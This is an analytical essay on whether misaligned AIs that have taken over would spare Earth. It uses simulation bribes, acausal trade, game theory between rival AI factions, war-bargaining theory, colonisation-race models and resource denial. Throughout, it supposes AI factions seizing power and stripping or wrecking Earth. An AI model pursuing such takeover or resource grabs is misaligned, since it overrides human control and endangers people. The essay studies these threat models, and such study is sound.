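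In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares accepts that an AI might store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens. But the aliens would have to exist, care about humans in particular, and be willing to outbid anyone who wanted something else. The AI would also have to expect all this before it destroyed Earth.

Buyers who respected people's wishes would pay more for people who were alive and free. Others might want a zoo, or an untouched record to study. One of Greenblatt's commenters argued that scans would appeal to the widest range of buyers, since an AI could rebuild the Solar System later for anyone who wanted that too. The hope of a future sale therefore gives an AI more reason to scan people than to leave Earth alone.

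Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that simulators could pay. He traces the idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. It works like this:

1. Some civilisation builds superintelligences that share its goals. It might be humanity, in a world where things went better.
2. It uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI.
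3. When a misaligned AI takes over in one of the simulations, the simulators watch what it does. If it spares the people there, they give it some of their own resources in the real world.
4. An AI that has just taken over cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, so it spares its people in case it is.

Suppose an AI that spares its planet receives ten real planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is not. If p is the probability that it is in a simulation, it expects to gain 10p planets and lose 1 − p, so it should spare the planet whenever p is above 1/11. If p is 1/2, its expected net gain is 4.5 planets.

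The people an AI spares could not compensate it themselves, because they would be drawing on what it left them and would return less than it gave up. In Soares's example, an AI gives people half the universe and they give back 1%, so it ends up with 51% when it could have kept everything. The compensation therefore has to come from a civilisation that kept control of its own AIs.

Soares doubts that a civilisation able to simulate AIs would spend resources on rewarding those that spare humanity. Simulators might prefer to reward something else, such as building gold obelisks, and kind ones would have many other good causes to support. He also expects an AI to work out that it is in the real world, which has far more computing power than any simulation. For example, it could test this by solving problems whose answers are easy to check but take enormous computing power to find. Matolcsi answers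 that the simulation would only have to fool an AI that had just become capable of taking over. If necessary, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets and watch from nearby.

That answer is incomplete because Earth needs protection for much longer than an AI would stay young. An AI that later became sure it was in the real world could destroy Earth unless it had bound itself to keep its side of the deal.

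Soares and Matolcsi also argued about whether a distant civilisation could know which AI to make its offers to. Soares thinks it would spread its offers over so many possible AIs that hardly anything would reach the real one. Matolcsi replied that a young AI wouldn't know which kinds of AI exist either, so it couldn't rule out being one of the simulated ones. His reply seems right for an AI that is that ignorant, but Soares was not persuaded.

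The third kind of compensation, which decision theorists call acausal trade, involves no contact. Two agents too far apart to ever exchange a signal each work out what the other wants and how it reasons. Each then does something the other wants, because it expects the other to do the same only for agents that behave this way. One participant in the discussion under *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* argues that the version with simulations works even for agents that consider only what their actions cause. Without simulations, agents would have to reason in a more unusual way.

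Soares accepts that some agents might reason like this, but says they wouldn't be friendly, because they would cooperate only when they got more of what they wanted. He also argues that kind agents elsewhere would achieve more by supporting civilisations whose AIs were already friendly than by bribing a hostile AI to spare Earth. Greenblatt replies that only a tiny fraction of these agents would have to compensate the AI, because it would be giving up so little. Since nobody knows whether such agents exist or what they want, this looks like a weak basis for expecting Earth to survive.

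### When several AIs hold power

If there are several AIs, there are more chances that one cares about people and more chances that one doesn't. Suppose that five factions each have the same independent chance of caring enough to spare Earth:

| Chance that each faction cares | At least one cares | All five care |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 59% |

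Real factions would probably be less independent than this. If companies had trained them in similar ways, or if they were copies of the same model, it would be more likely that either all of them cared or none did.

One caring faction could keep some people alive in shelters or as digital copies, provided it could defend them. But Earth would stay habitable only if every faction able to build there held back. More factions therefore make it more likely that some people survive, but less likely that Earth stays habitable. They also strengthen Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only one AI to want all the sunlight.

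Outside payment also becomes less useful, because somebody who wanted to save Earth would have to pay every faction that could destroy it. Brain scans are easy to copy, so factions that all had them would compete to sell them and drive the price down. A payment that arrives in a million years also doesn't help a faction that might lose a war this year. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, similarly argues that agents who reason in terms of acausal trade may do well by their own standards without ending up with more resources. He expects selection to work against them where keeping such bargains takes a lot of resources.

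However, a caring faction could also offer trades of its own. If the others wanted Earth only for its materials and its capacity to shed heat, the caring faction could offer them something worth slightly more, perhaps a larger share of the asteroids or of the Sun's light. It would have to trust them to leave Earth alone afterward.

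## Whether rival AIs could agree to spare Earth

A faction that wants to keep Earth habitable needs its rivals to agree. In the earlier case, two equal factions, A and B, have each doubled their industry six times on Earth, where a doubling takes one year. Each can either leave now and put all its new industry in space, where a doubling takes 25% longer, or stay on Earth for four more doublings before leaving.

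If even one of them stays, its waste heat will warm the planet by about 6 K before feedbacks, and probably by more than twice that in the end. Earth therefore stays habitable only if both leave. Let the reachable universe be worth 100 points, and suppose the factions end up dividing it in proportion to their industry:

| | B leaves now | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves now** | A 50, B 50 | A 36, B 64 |
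| **A stays** | A 64, B 36 | A 50, B 50 |

If both AIs leave Earth and sunlight to humanity, they fall a year behind where they would have been. About one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable in that time, so each loses a hundred-millionth of a point.

If neither faction cares about Earth, each does better by staying, whatever the other does, so both stay and each gets 50. Leaving together would have been very slightly worse for both, so they would gain nothing from a treaty to leave Earth.

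If both factions value a habitable Earth at 1 point, each gets 51 when both leave. But a faction that stays while the other leaves gets 64, so both stay and end up with 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a binding agreement, a faction would leave only if it expected its rival to leave too and valued Earth at more than 14 points.

If only A cares, and values Earth at 1 point, it can offer B half a point to leave. Both then end up with 50.5. This would work even if A cared far less, as long as it valued a habitable Earth at more than the one part in 5 billion that the two factions would lose between them. If A were willing to give up a billionth of the reachable universe, it could cover that loss five times over. But A has to be able to trust B to leave.

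### Catching a cheat in time

Suppose both factions promise to leave and B secretly stays. Once A notices, it goes back to building on Earth too, and B keeps whatever lead it has gained:

| Time before A responds | B's final score |
|---|---|
| Four years | 64 |
| One year | 53.5 |
| One month | 50.3 |
| One day | 50.01 |

If B values Earth at 1 point, it will keep the agreement as long as it expects A to respond to a breach within a month, because breaking it would gain B 0.3 points but lose it 1. If B values Earth at only a billionth of the reachable universe, A would have to respond within about a second to deter it.

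Cheating on this scale would be hard to hide. In its first month, B would add about 38 trillion watts of waste heat, twice humanity's current energy use, and A's satellites could detect it. Secret research or weapons work would be much harder to spot.

Factions that care little or nothing about Earth would need some other penalty for cheating. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a proposal that countries signing an environmental treaty should first deposit large sums of money, which they lose if they break it. In this game, a deposit of 1% of each faction's industry would outweigh the gain from a month's cheating. But it would be difficult to find someone to hold the deposits whom neither faction could rob.

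### Why rational rivals still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever go to war, since both could avoid the losses of war by settling first. Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability p, and A and B's losses from fighting would be fractions a and b of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between p − a and p + b.

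A range of settlements that both sides prefer to war always exists if both would lose something by fighting, the stakes can be divided, and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon concludes that rational states fight mainly because they hide information or can't trust each other's promises. He finds stakes that can't be divided a less convincing explanation.

**Hidden information.** If both sides are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 from war, so no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining its plan of attack would have ruined it.

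AIs might get around this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi thinks such methods could conceivably let rivals disclose only what they need for bargaining. But proving a mathematical statement is easier than proving how many weapons an AI has hidden in the asteroid belt, and Assadi warns that technology could also make deception more effective.

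Rivals may fight because nobody can enforce their promises not to attack. Fearon compares states that would gain a lot by striking first to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Each side can then expect $55 from a surprise attack, and no split of the $100 gives both sides that much.

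Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first has often ruled out peace among states. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, yet their states had been at peace for years with the same weapons. Superintelligences that kept inventing new weapons would have less experience of living peacefully with them to reassure them.

A shift in power can also cause a war, because the side that is getting stronger can't promise not to demand more later. In Fearon's model, the side that is getting weaker attacks at once if

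δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ is the rival's chance of winning a war now, and p₂ is its chance in every later period. c is the harm war would do to the weaker side, measured against the value of holding everything in dispute for one period, and δ is how much that side values the next period relative to this one. For a very patient faction, δ is close to 1, so the right-hand side is close to zero and almost any lasting shift in power is worth a war. This is a problem for the hopeful side, because the patient AIs that would mind a month's delay least would have the most reason to fight a rival about to gain a month's lead.

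Fearon also describes a remedy. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their neighbours make compensating gains, so that nobody had a reason to attack them. AI factions could do the same with factories and computers, which are probably easier to hand over than provinces. If leaving Earth held A back more than B, B could give A some of its own machines to make up the difference.

Earth's industry is also a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon finds that this problem arises only if the smallest possible transfer would sharply change one side's chances in a war. Factions could avoid it by withdrawing from Earth a few factories at a time, unless a single site, such as the only advanced chip plant, would change those chances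 sharply by itself.

**Stakes that can't be divided.** No treaty can keep half of Earth habitable, because heat from one faction's factories warms the whole planet. But factions can divide up the heat they are allowed to produce, and they can compensate each other with asteroids or sunlight. Fearon points out that mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another problem of trust, because two sides can always draw lots for something they can't split, but each has to trust the other to accept the result if it loses.

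*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, adds another reason to fight, which it calls the costs of peace. Two factions that distrusted each other might have to devote a tenth of their resources to defence for billions of years. A war that eliminated one of them could use up less of the winner's resources than that. Merging would avoid both the war and the need for the two factions to defend against each other.

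*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to rivalry between states before anyone has built advanced AI, and concludes that unenforceable promises create a significant risk of war. Superintelligences could make their promises more credible than states can, if their methods for doing so worked.

### Reading code and building a joint successor

Many writers expect AIs to cooperate much better than people. An AI could rewrite itself so that it had to keep a promise, then show its code as proof. Yudkowsky, whom Assadi quotes, thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as a single agent.

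Assadi is not convinced. Today's AI systems consist mostly of huge arrays of numbers set by training, and scaled-up versions might understand their own code no better than people understand their brains. Assadi acknowledges that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, but that would take time, and the industry on Earth would keep doubling in the meantime. An AI would also have to prove that it was running the code it showed and that it had no other copies elsewhere.

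Rivals could instead build robots together to enforce a treaty, or hand all their power to a joint successor, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the scenario *AI 2027*. Each side would then worry that the other had tampered with the design. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers write code that looks innocent but does something malicious. The 2015 task was to cheat in a nuclear disarmament inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

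Superintelligences would be better than people at finding and hiding such tricks. Two AIs of similar ability might still build a successor they both trusted by keeping the design simple and checking every part together. It is hard to say whether they could do this before Earth overheated, because no equally matched rivals have tried anything like it.

If A and B succeeded, their successor would have some mixture of their goals. Suppose it gave A's points and B's points equal weight. As before, it would then spare Earth if a habitable Earth was worth more to A than the one part in 5 billion that both would lose. If neither A nor B cared about Earth, their successor wouldn't either.

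### The claim that competition removes every avoidable cost

The best-known statement of this claim is in Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). In a passage reprinted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, he imagines competitors who discover that they can do better by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice succeed, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end the survivors are equally competitive again, but they have lost what they sacrificed.

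Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* summarises one of Scott Alexander's fourteen examples of coordination failure, in which a group of fishermen would all gain if everyone used filters. They can't punish anyone who refuses, so the filters go unused. Earth would be in a similar position if every faction wanted to spare it and none could stop the others from building there.

Assadi calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they outnumbered them when the two groups fought over territory. Assadi also draws on Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, an early treatment of the subject. In Bostrom's most extreme example, digital minds stop being conscious altogether because consciousness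 doesn't help them compete.

According to Assadi, people can choose their future only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- A world government can forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
- The competitors coordinate well enough to forbid such practices themselves.
- Defence is so much easier than attack that a group can ignore its competitors and survive.

The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that all three conditions fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. Assadi doesn't argue for a particular number, only that ruling out such a future requires a lot of confidence in at least one of the conditions.

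There are good replies to the claim that competition removes everything it can. Alexander lists things that hold the process back, including surplus resources and coordination. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that he seems to assume everyone is completely selfish, and that the outlook improves a lot if they are only 95% selfish. A faction that gave the other 5% of its concern to Earth would value the planet at 5 points in the game above. It would still cheat if nobody was watching, but it would keep its promise if its rival could respond within about 17 months. Concern for Earth helps much less if AIs care about the planet only a billionth as much as they care about everything else.

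Assadi notes that many practices that seem to be a disadvantage survive today, such as strict limits on nuclear power. But the world may be changing too fast for competition to have removed them yet. With only two or three AI factions, there might also be too few competitors for careless factions to replace careful ones. A faction whose share of all industry has slipped to 48.6% still exists, and it can keep caring about whatever it likes unless its rival attacks.

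Another reply, which Assadi credits to Shulman and Christiano, is that a group with unusual values could compete as hard as everyone else at first and act on its values once it was safe. This would work if defence eventually became much easier than attack and the group could afford to wait. A group that wanted to fill distant galaxies with art could wait a billion years, but one that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to act sooner, because ten or so doublings of all-out competition would ruin the planet.

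### What a faction that cares could ask for

A treaty between AIs could let each of them spare Earth without losing ground to the others, but it would not give them a reason to spare it. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom argues that a world with a single decision-maker at the top could avoid arms races and a race to colonise space, but that such a world could be good, bad or neutral. If all the factions agreed to strip Earth, the result would not count as an evolutionary future under Assadi's definition, because they would have chosen it.

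The settlements Fearon describes also protect those who can threaten a war. His examples of bargains between states include the American purchases of Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, in which the governments did not consult most of the people who lived there. Humanity would be in a similar position after a takeover, unless one of the negotiating factions wanted something on humanity's behalf.

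That faction could ask for a permanent limit on industry on Earth rather than a complete stop. People could live with the waste heat from six doublings, so A could propose a limit at that level, keep the factories already on Earth as part of its own share, and let B have equally productive ones elsewhere. B would lose only the chance to grow faster on Earth for a few more years.

B would accept as little as a hundred-millionth of a point for Earth, but it could hold out for nearly everything that Earth is worth to A. B would therefore have a reason to pretend it badly wanted Earth's metals, while A would have a reason to hide how much it cared about Earth. This is Fearon's problem of hidden information again. If A hid its interest too well, B might conclude that nobody would offer anything for Earth.

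The minimum B would accept would also be much higher if B were impatient. If both factions valued everything 1% less for each year they had to wait, each would lose half a point from the year's delay. A would then have to value Earth at more than a full point to make a deal worthwhile. With ten factions instead of two, any one of A's nine rivals could wreck the agreement by staying, so each could demand most of what A was willing to offer.

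A might also be able to save people without a deal. Feeding everyone on crops grown under lamps would take roughly 160 trillion watts of electricity, and A would have more than 5,000 trillion watts by the time Earth became too hot. If A could defend the shelters, building them would therefore take about 3% of its industry, or 0.8 points. If A cared only about keeping people alive, it would give B no more than about 0.8 points to leave Earth. If B asked for more, A would build the shelters and go back to using the planet itself.

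## Models of selection among colonists

A treaty to limit industry on Earth can work only if each faction can detect a breach and respond to it. Both are much harder between stars, where even a signal takes years to arrive. Some writers conclude that competition would eventually determine how interstellar colonists behave, regardless of what the AIs that first sent them wanted. A faction that gave something up for Earth's sake might fall behind and leave no descendants at the frontier.

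### Seeds and oases

Hanson turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He treats space as a desert with scattered oases, mainly stars. A seed is a probe that can build copies of itself. It lands at an oasis and grows a colony from the resources there, and the colony then launches seeds towards other oases. Nobody can reserve an empty star, so the first seed to land gets it.

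Hanson states his assumptions openly:

- Nothing travels faster than light.
- Colonists differ in what they want, or their wants change over the generations, and each colony can act on its own.
- The expansion goes on for many generations before it meets colonists from somewhere else.
- Technology has stopped improving, and every colony has the same technology.
- Some stars may be harder to defend against later arrivals than others, but the model ignores this.

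Under these assumptions the fastest colonists come to dominate the edge of the expansion, a process called frontier selection. Hanson measures a colony's success by the number of its seeds that survive their journey:

G = R / (C × A)

R is the amount of resources the colony has for seeds when it launches them, and C is the amount needed to build and launch each seed. A is the number of seeds that must be launched for one to arrive, so a more dangerous journey means a larger A.

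Suppose that G, the average number of surviving seeds per colony, is 1,000 at the frontier. Some colonists could fly farther before stopping, or leave earlier with fewer seeds. Fewer of their seeds would survive, but they would pull ahead of the others, and their descendants would become the new frontier. Colonists can keep making this trade until G falls to 1, below which they would die out. The frontier therefore settles at the highest average speed that keeps G at 1.

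In an example with invented numbers, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of those still working fail in each light year of travel. A seed needs ten years to stop and set up its first factory. After that, the number of seeds its colony could launch doubles every year until year 30, when the best resources run out and doubling starts to take ten years.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Light years flown | Seeds that survive (G) | Average speed, as a share of light speed |
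|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 25% |
| 30 | about 1 million | 10 | about 1,000 | 20% |
| 30 | about 1 million | 20 | 1 | 29% |
| 40 | about 2 million | 21 | 1 | 26% |

The slowest colonists establish a thousand new colonies at every stop. The fastest wait until growth slows, then lose nearly a million seeds to get one of them 20 light years away.

Hanson proves that frontier colonists wait before launching new seeds whenever seeds face the same risk in every light year. The best time to launch is when a colony's current growth rate has fallen to its average since landing. While growth is still speeding up, another year at the oasis raises that average and so makes the whole journey faster.

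Frontier colonists would also devote many resources to making seeds tougher. If each seed's risk per light year is constant, a million seeds with half that risk are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. Hanson's 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* describes colonists who devote almost nothing to luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Keeping a planet habitable for somebody else would be such a luxury.

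### What the frontier leaves behind

Hanson's model predicts that such colonists would leave at least some star systems partly unused. He compares the expansion to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the thick trunks. Colonists take whatever supports fast growth and skip projects whose benefits come too late, which could include collecting most of a star's light or extracting much of its mass.

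Colonists who fall behind still want what their ancestors wanted, so they hurry to catch up. They settle for worse stars and stay longer at each, but they will not accept growth below a certain rate. Far behind the frontier there would be few colonists, some abandoned equipment and a great deal of unused matter and starlight. Hanson was partly trying to explain why astronomers see no aliens. He cites a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that the matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light. An expansion might have passed through our region long ago and missed us.

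A quiet region might not stay quiet, however, because slower colonists could follow and use what the first ones left. Hanson says he has hardly considered this and calls it perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. In the later essay he adds that a few colonists who stayed behind, even at rare oases, could soon refill the whole neighbourhood. Selection works only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, so what those few wanted would be largely arbitrary and might even include looking after a planet.

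Hanson has limited confidence in his model as a whole. He estimates at least a 5% chance that its assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

### Earth before the colonists leave

Hanson also applies his model to our own Solar System. Economic growth has tended to speed up over human history, and he concludes that colonists with the preferences that selection favours would not leave until growth began to slow.

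This is bad for Earth, because the growth of an industry that could use the whole Sun would still be accelerating long after its heat had made the planet uninhabitable. Hanson allows that a planet might count as an oasis of its own, but even if growth were confined to Earth, limits on shedding heat would probably not slow it until the planet was already too hot for people.

The resources that colonists leave unused in Hanson's model are also not the ones that would need to be spared to protect Earth. Early in an industrial expansion, Earth's mines, power stations and factories are easy to use, and the Sun's mass is much harder. Colonists might therefore ruin the only planet where people can live and still leave most of the Sun alone.

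If the colonists did move on, Earth would eventually cool once their factories stopped. People who had survived in shelters might then be able to go outside again, unless the colonists had dug up too much of the planet or left anyone behind to use it.

Frontier selection may not force AIs to ruin Earth, because it takes many generations and Earth's fate depends on the first few doublings of industry. If one of two equal factions grows 1% more slowly, it still has about 48% of their combined industry after ten doublings. Hanson applies his model to the earliest colonists only if they already have the preferences that selection would later favour, or want their descendants to win the race. A single faction with that ambition could start competing ruthlessly on the first day, but selection would not have produced that ambition.

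The other reason is distance. Hanson thinks nobody could enforce a claim to empty stars against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Within the Solar System, sunlight reaches Earth in eight minutes and Neptune in about four hours, so factions could watch one another and retaliate. In the 2008 essay, Hanson argues that a growing, innovating home region could send richer and more advanced forces to overrun early colonists who broke its rules, and that it would lose this power only as its growth slowed. Earth is therefore most at risk during a period when factions can still enforce an agreement.

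### Racing first and pursuing other aims later

Shulman argues that even at the frontier, selection need not eliminate colonists who care about something other than speed. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand as fast as the second until it has reached the most distant galaxies, and then use what it has claimed to create those lives.

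The probes of a civilisation that cared about happiness would need an extra instruction to change what they do later. A probe already has to carry an enormous amount of information about engineering and navigation, so Shulman thinks the instruction might add a billionth to its data. Data storage would make up only a small part of the probe's weight, so the instruction might slow travel by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, this civilisation would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

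In an endless universe, even a speed difference of one part in a trillion would eventually be fatal to the slower colonists. Over a trillion trillion light years, they would fall a trillion light years behind and be surrounded. But the reachable universe extends only some billions of light years, and over that range random differences in the distances between stars, or a few collisions with meteorites, would matter more than the difference in speed. Shulman also expects machines to copy their goals far more accurately than living things copy genes, because they can compare several copies and correct errors. This would leave few new variants for selection to act on.

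Hanson replied that patient colonists could keep a large fraction of the unburned resources if they controlled a large fraction of the frontier at the beginning. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for their own purposes only after it had fallen too far behind to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

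The expansion Sandberg (2018) describes in *Space races* would leave even less room for selection. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, whereas Sandberg thinks probes could fly directly to distant galaxies. Crossing our galaxy in hops of 20 light years would take about 5,000 generations, while a direct flight would take one. Even where stopping to refuel would extend a probe's range, Sandberg finds that one stop every billion years gives most of the benefit. *[Crosspost] Relativistic Colonization* disputes the plan of launching everything from one solar system and proposes an expansion closer to Hanson's, which would leave more room for selection.

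Patience also works only if colonists can hold what they have claimed. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses the philosopher Phil Torres's argument that colonising space would lead to catastrophic conflict, and that every second of delay is therefore desirable. In a reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage between stars. Defenders could destroy their own resources before an invader took them, and the invader could take any of billions of undefended stars instead. If he is right, a colony that stopped racing would not lose its star to a faster one.

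Ćirković also doubts that machines would inherit the aggression that natural selection gave to animals. But he then argues that an AI that wanted as many spaceships as possible would outcompete one that wanted as many paperclips as possible, until paperclip-makers had almost disappeared. That is an argument from selection, and Shulman's reply applies to it because an AI that wanted paperclips could build spaceships first.

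### A loss that can't wait

A faction can't race first and spare Earth later, because the planet would be uninhabitable by then. It could still store scans of people's brains, which would only be more data, and later build a habitable planet for the copies. Shulman's reply therefore works quite well for digital copies but not for Earth.

Unlike a permanent handicap, a delay at the start of the race doesn't grow with distance. A probe that leaves a month late arrives a month late wherever it goes. Shulman's extra instruction would make a probe about nine hours late after a billion light years and four days late after ten billion. In the race to distant galaxies, a month's delay matters almost as little as the instruction.

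The danger is that the month also leaves the considerate faction with less industry. In Sandberg's simplest case, two groups launch at the same time with the same technology. The richer group uses its extra energy to send the same probes to the same places faster, and gets everything.

If industry doubles every year, a faction one month ahead of its rival has 6% more energy. Suppose the rival's probes travel at 96% of the speed of light and the leading faction puts 6% more energy into each of its probes. Over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of space, the leading faction's probes would arrive about 3 million years earlier. A faction that falls a month behind could therefore lose every distant galaxy.

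This extreme result depends on how fast probes can go. Gas and dust hit a fast probe like a beam of radiation, and Sandberg estimates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. If both factions had enough energy to reach the highest practical speed, they could use extra energy only to launch more probes. Each probe would then have the same chance of winning a galaxy, so a faction with 48.6% of the industry would get about 48.6% of the galaxies.

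The lottery seems more likely than the total defeat if AIs learn to turn matter into energy with little waste. Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system would then be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of the speed of light. With less efficient engines, energy could remain scarce enough for a small lead to be decisive.

A weaker faction might also catch up after leaving the Solar System. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of the system's resources sends probes to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group's slower probes would take 361 years to fly there directly, but they can arrive after 214 years if the group first gathers resources around nearby stars. Sandberg points out that the stronger group would be making a major mistake by leaving those stars unclaimed, so a considerate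 faction can't count on its rivals to do so.

### How much a race would burn

In 2026, Greenblatt and Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, disagreed online about whether burning more resources would win a faction more of the universe. Greenblatt's best guess was that AIs could send an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed using a very small fraction of their resources, so burning more wouldn't help. He said he had not looked into it seriously. Wei Dai replied with an argument, written by a language model, that the energy a probe needs rises without limit as it approaches the speed of light.

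Another participant objected that the extra speed soon stops being useful. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy and saves 9 million years over a billion light years. Reaching 99.99% more than triples the energy and saves only another 900,000 years. But if the first to arrive takes everything, even a lead of a few years could be worth the energy. Physical limits on speed are therefore a better reason than diminishing returns to expect factions to stop using more energy to go faster.

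Wei Dai conceded that the argument about speed wasn't conclusive, but thought a faction could still gain by sending more colony ships and warships. In his model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second one. If they burn amounts a and b of what they own, the first player ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b)

Each does best by burning 0.25, half of what it started with. They then split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had burned anything.

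Players burn more when the prize is larger. If the prize is V galaxies, each player burns V/4, or everything it has if that is less. A prize of two galaxies is enough to make both players burn everything they started with. The Solar System is tiny compared with what lies beyond it, so in a contest like this factions would burn their whole home region, including Earth. However, the model assumes that burning more always wins a larger share, which Greenblatt doubts.

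Wei Dai also challenged the assumption that a careful faction can always copy a ruthless one. In another of his games, A and B take turns with a button that gives whoever presses it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both players. Each values its own victory at 3 points and destruction at 0. A would also get 2 points if B won, but B would get nothing if A won. If A waits, B will press the button, and A will get 1.2 points on average. If A presses it first, A will average 1.8 points. A does best by surrendering, which gives it 2 points.

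A faction that cared about what happened after it lost could give way to one that didn't. Greenblatt expected negotiation to be fairly easy, because he thought few AIs would want only to expand. Wei Dai answered that the two players in his game, A and B, also avoid disaster, but the player who cares less wins.

One participant who had studied the question now gave only about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources. Hanson's papers never estimate how much colonists would burn, and this participant thought it could be less than a millionth of the total. That loss would be negligible to somebody concerned with the whole galaxy, but a millionth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars is equivalent to 100,000 solar systems, and the race would begin in our own solar system.

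## Destroying or seizing Earth to deny it to a rival

A race for resources could ruin Earth as a side effect of growth. A faction might also wreck or seize Earth to keep a rival from using it, even if the faction had no use for the planet. Retreating armies have often wrecked farms, mines and oil wells for the same reason, a practice known as resource denial.

### When denial pays

A faction gains by destroying an asset if

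qG > U + C

Here q is the chance that the faction will lose the asset to its rival if it doesn't destroy it. G is how much the rival's gain from the asset would hurt the faction. U is what the faction can still expect to get from the asset if it is left intact. C is what the faction would lose by destroying the asset, including losses from any retaliation.

Suppose factions A and B have 60 factories each and will divide a universe worth 100 points in proportion to their factories. A has 40 factories safely in space and 20 on Earth that B might capture.

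- If A keeps all 60, it gets 50 points.
- If B captures the 20 on Earth, A gets 33.3 points.
- If A destroys those 20, it gets 40 points.

Compared with destroying the factories, losing them to B would therefore leave A 6.7 points worse off, and keeping them would leave A 10 points better off. If A has a 90% chance of losing them, qG is 6 points and U is 1 point, so A should destroy them if C is less than 5 points. If C is zero, A should destroy them when the chance of losing them is above 60%, and if C is 2 points, when it is above 72%. If C is 7 points, A should not destroy them whatever the chance of losing them.

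The result also depends on how much of A's industry is on Earth:

| Share of A's industry on Earth | Points A saves by destroying it when sure to lose it | Chance of loss above which destruction pays, if C is zero |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | Never pays |
| Half | 8.3 | 67% |
| A third | 6.7 | 60% |
| A sixth | 3.8 | 55% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 50% |

A faction is most tempted to wreck its own factories on Earth when it has moved only part of its industry to space. If it has nothing in space, wrecking them gains it nothing, because it ends up with no industry whether it destroys them or loses them to a rival. If it has nearly finished moving, it has little left on Earth to deny.

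Destruction is less attractive if the rival can make repairs. If B could get half of the 20 factories working again, A would need to be at least 82% sure of losing them before destroying them made sense.

### Ukraine in 1941

On 27 June 1941, five days after Germany invaded, the Soviet government and Communist Party ordered people and valuable property moved east. About 550 large enterprises left Ukraine, according to UCRDC's *Evacuation of Soviet Ukraine*. Harrison (1992), in *Barbarossa*, describes the evacuation as improvised, because before the war it had been treasonous to suggest that an invader might get that far.

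Soviet workers took motors away and blew up what they couldn't move, such as furnaces and power stations. Priemel's *Occupying Ukraine* cites German estimates that at most 2,550 of 26,400 motors remained in the steel industry around the Dnipro river. But German troops took Mariupol by surprise and found its plants largely intact. A faction can avoid destroying things unnecessarily by waiting until defeat is nearly certain, but by then it may be too late to destroy them.

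The destruction of the mines kept a lot of coal from the Germans. Penter, in *Opfer zweier Diktaturen*, a study of forced labour in the Donbas coalfield, puts total output under the occupation at 4.07 million tonnes, about 5% of output in a single prewar year. The Germans had to ship 17.48 million tonnes of coal into the occupied Soviet territories. Part of the shortfall was due to hunger, which left many miners barely able to work.

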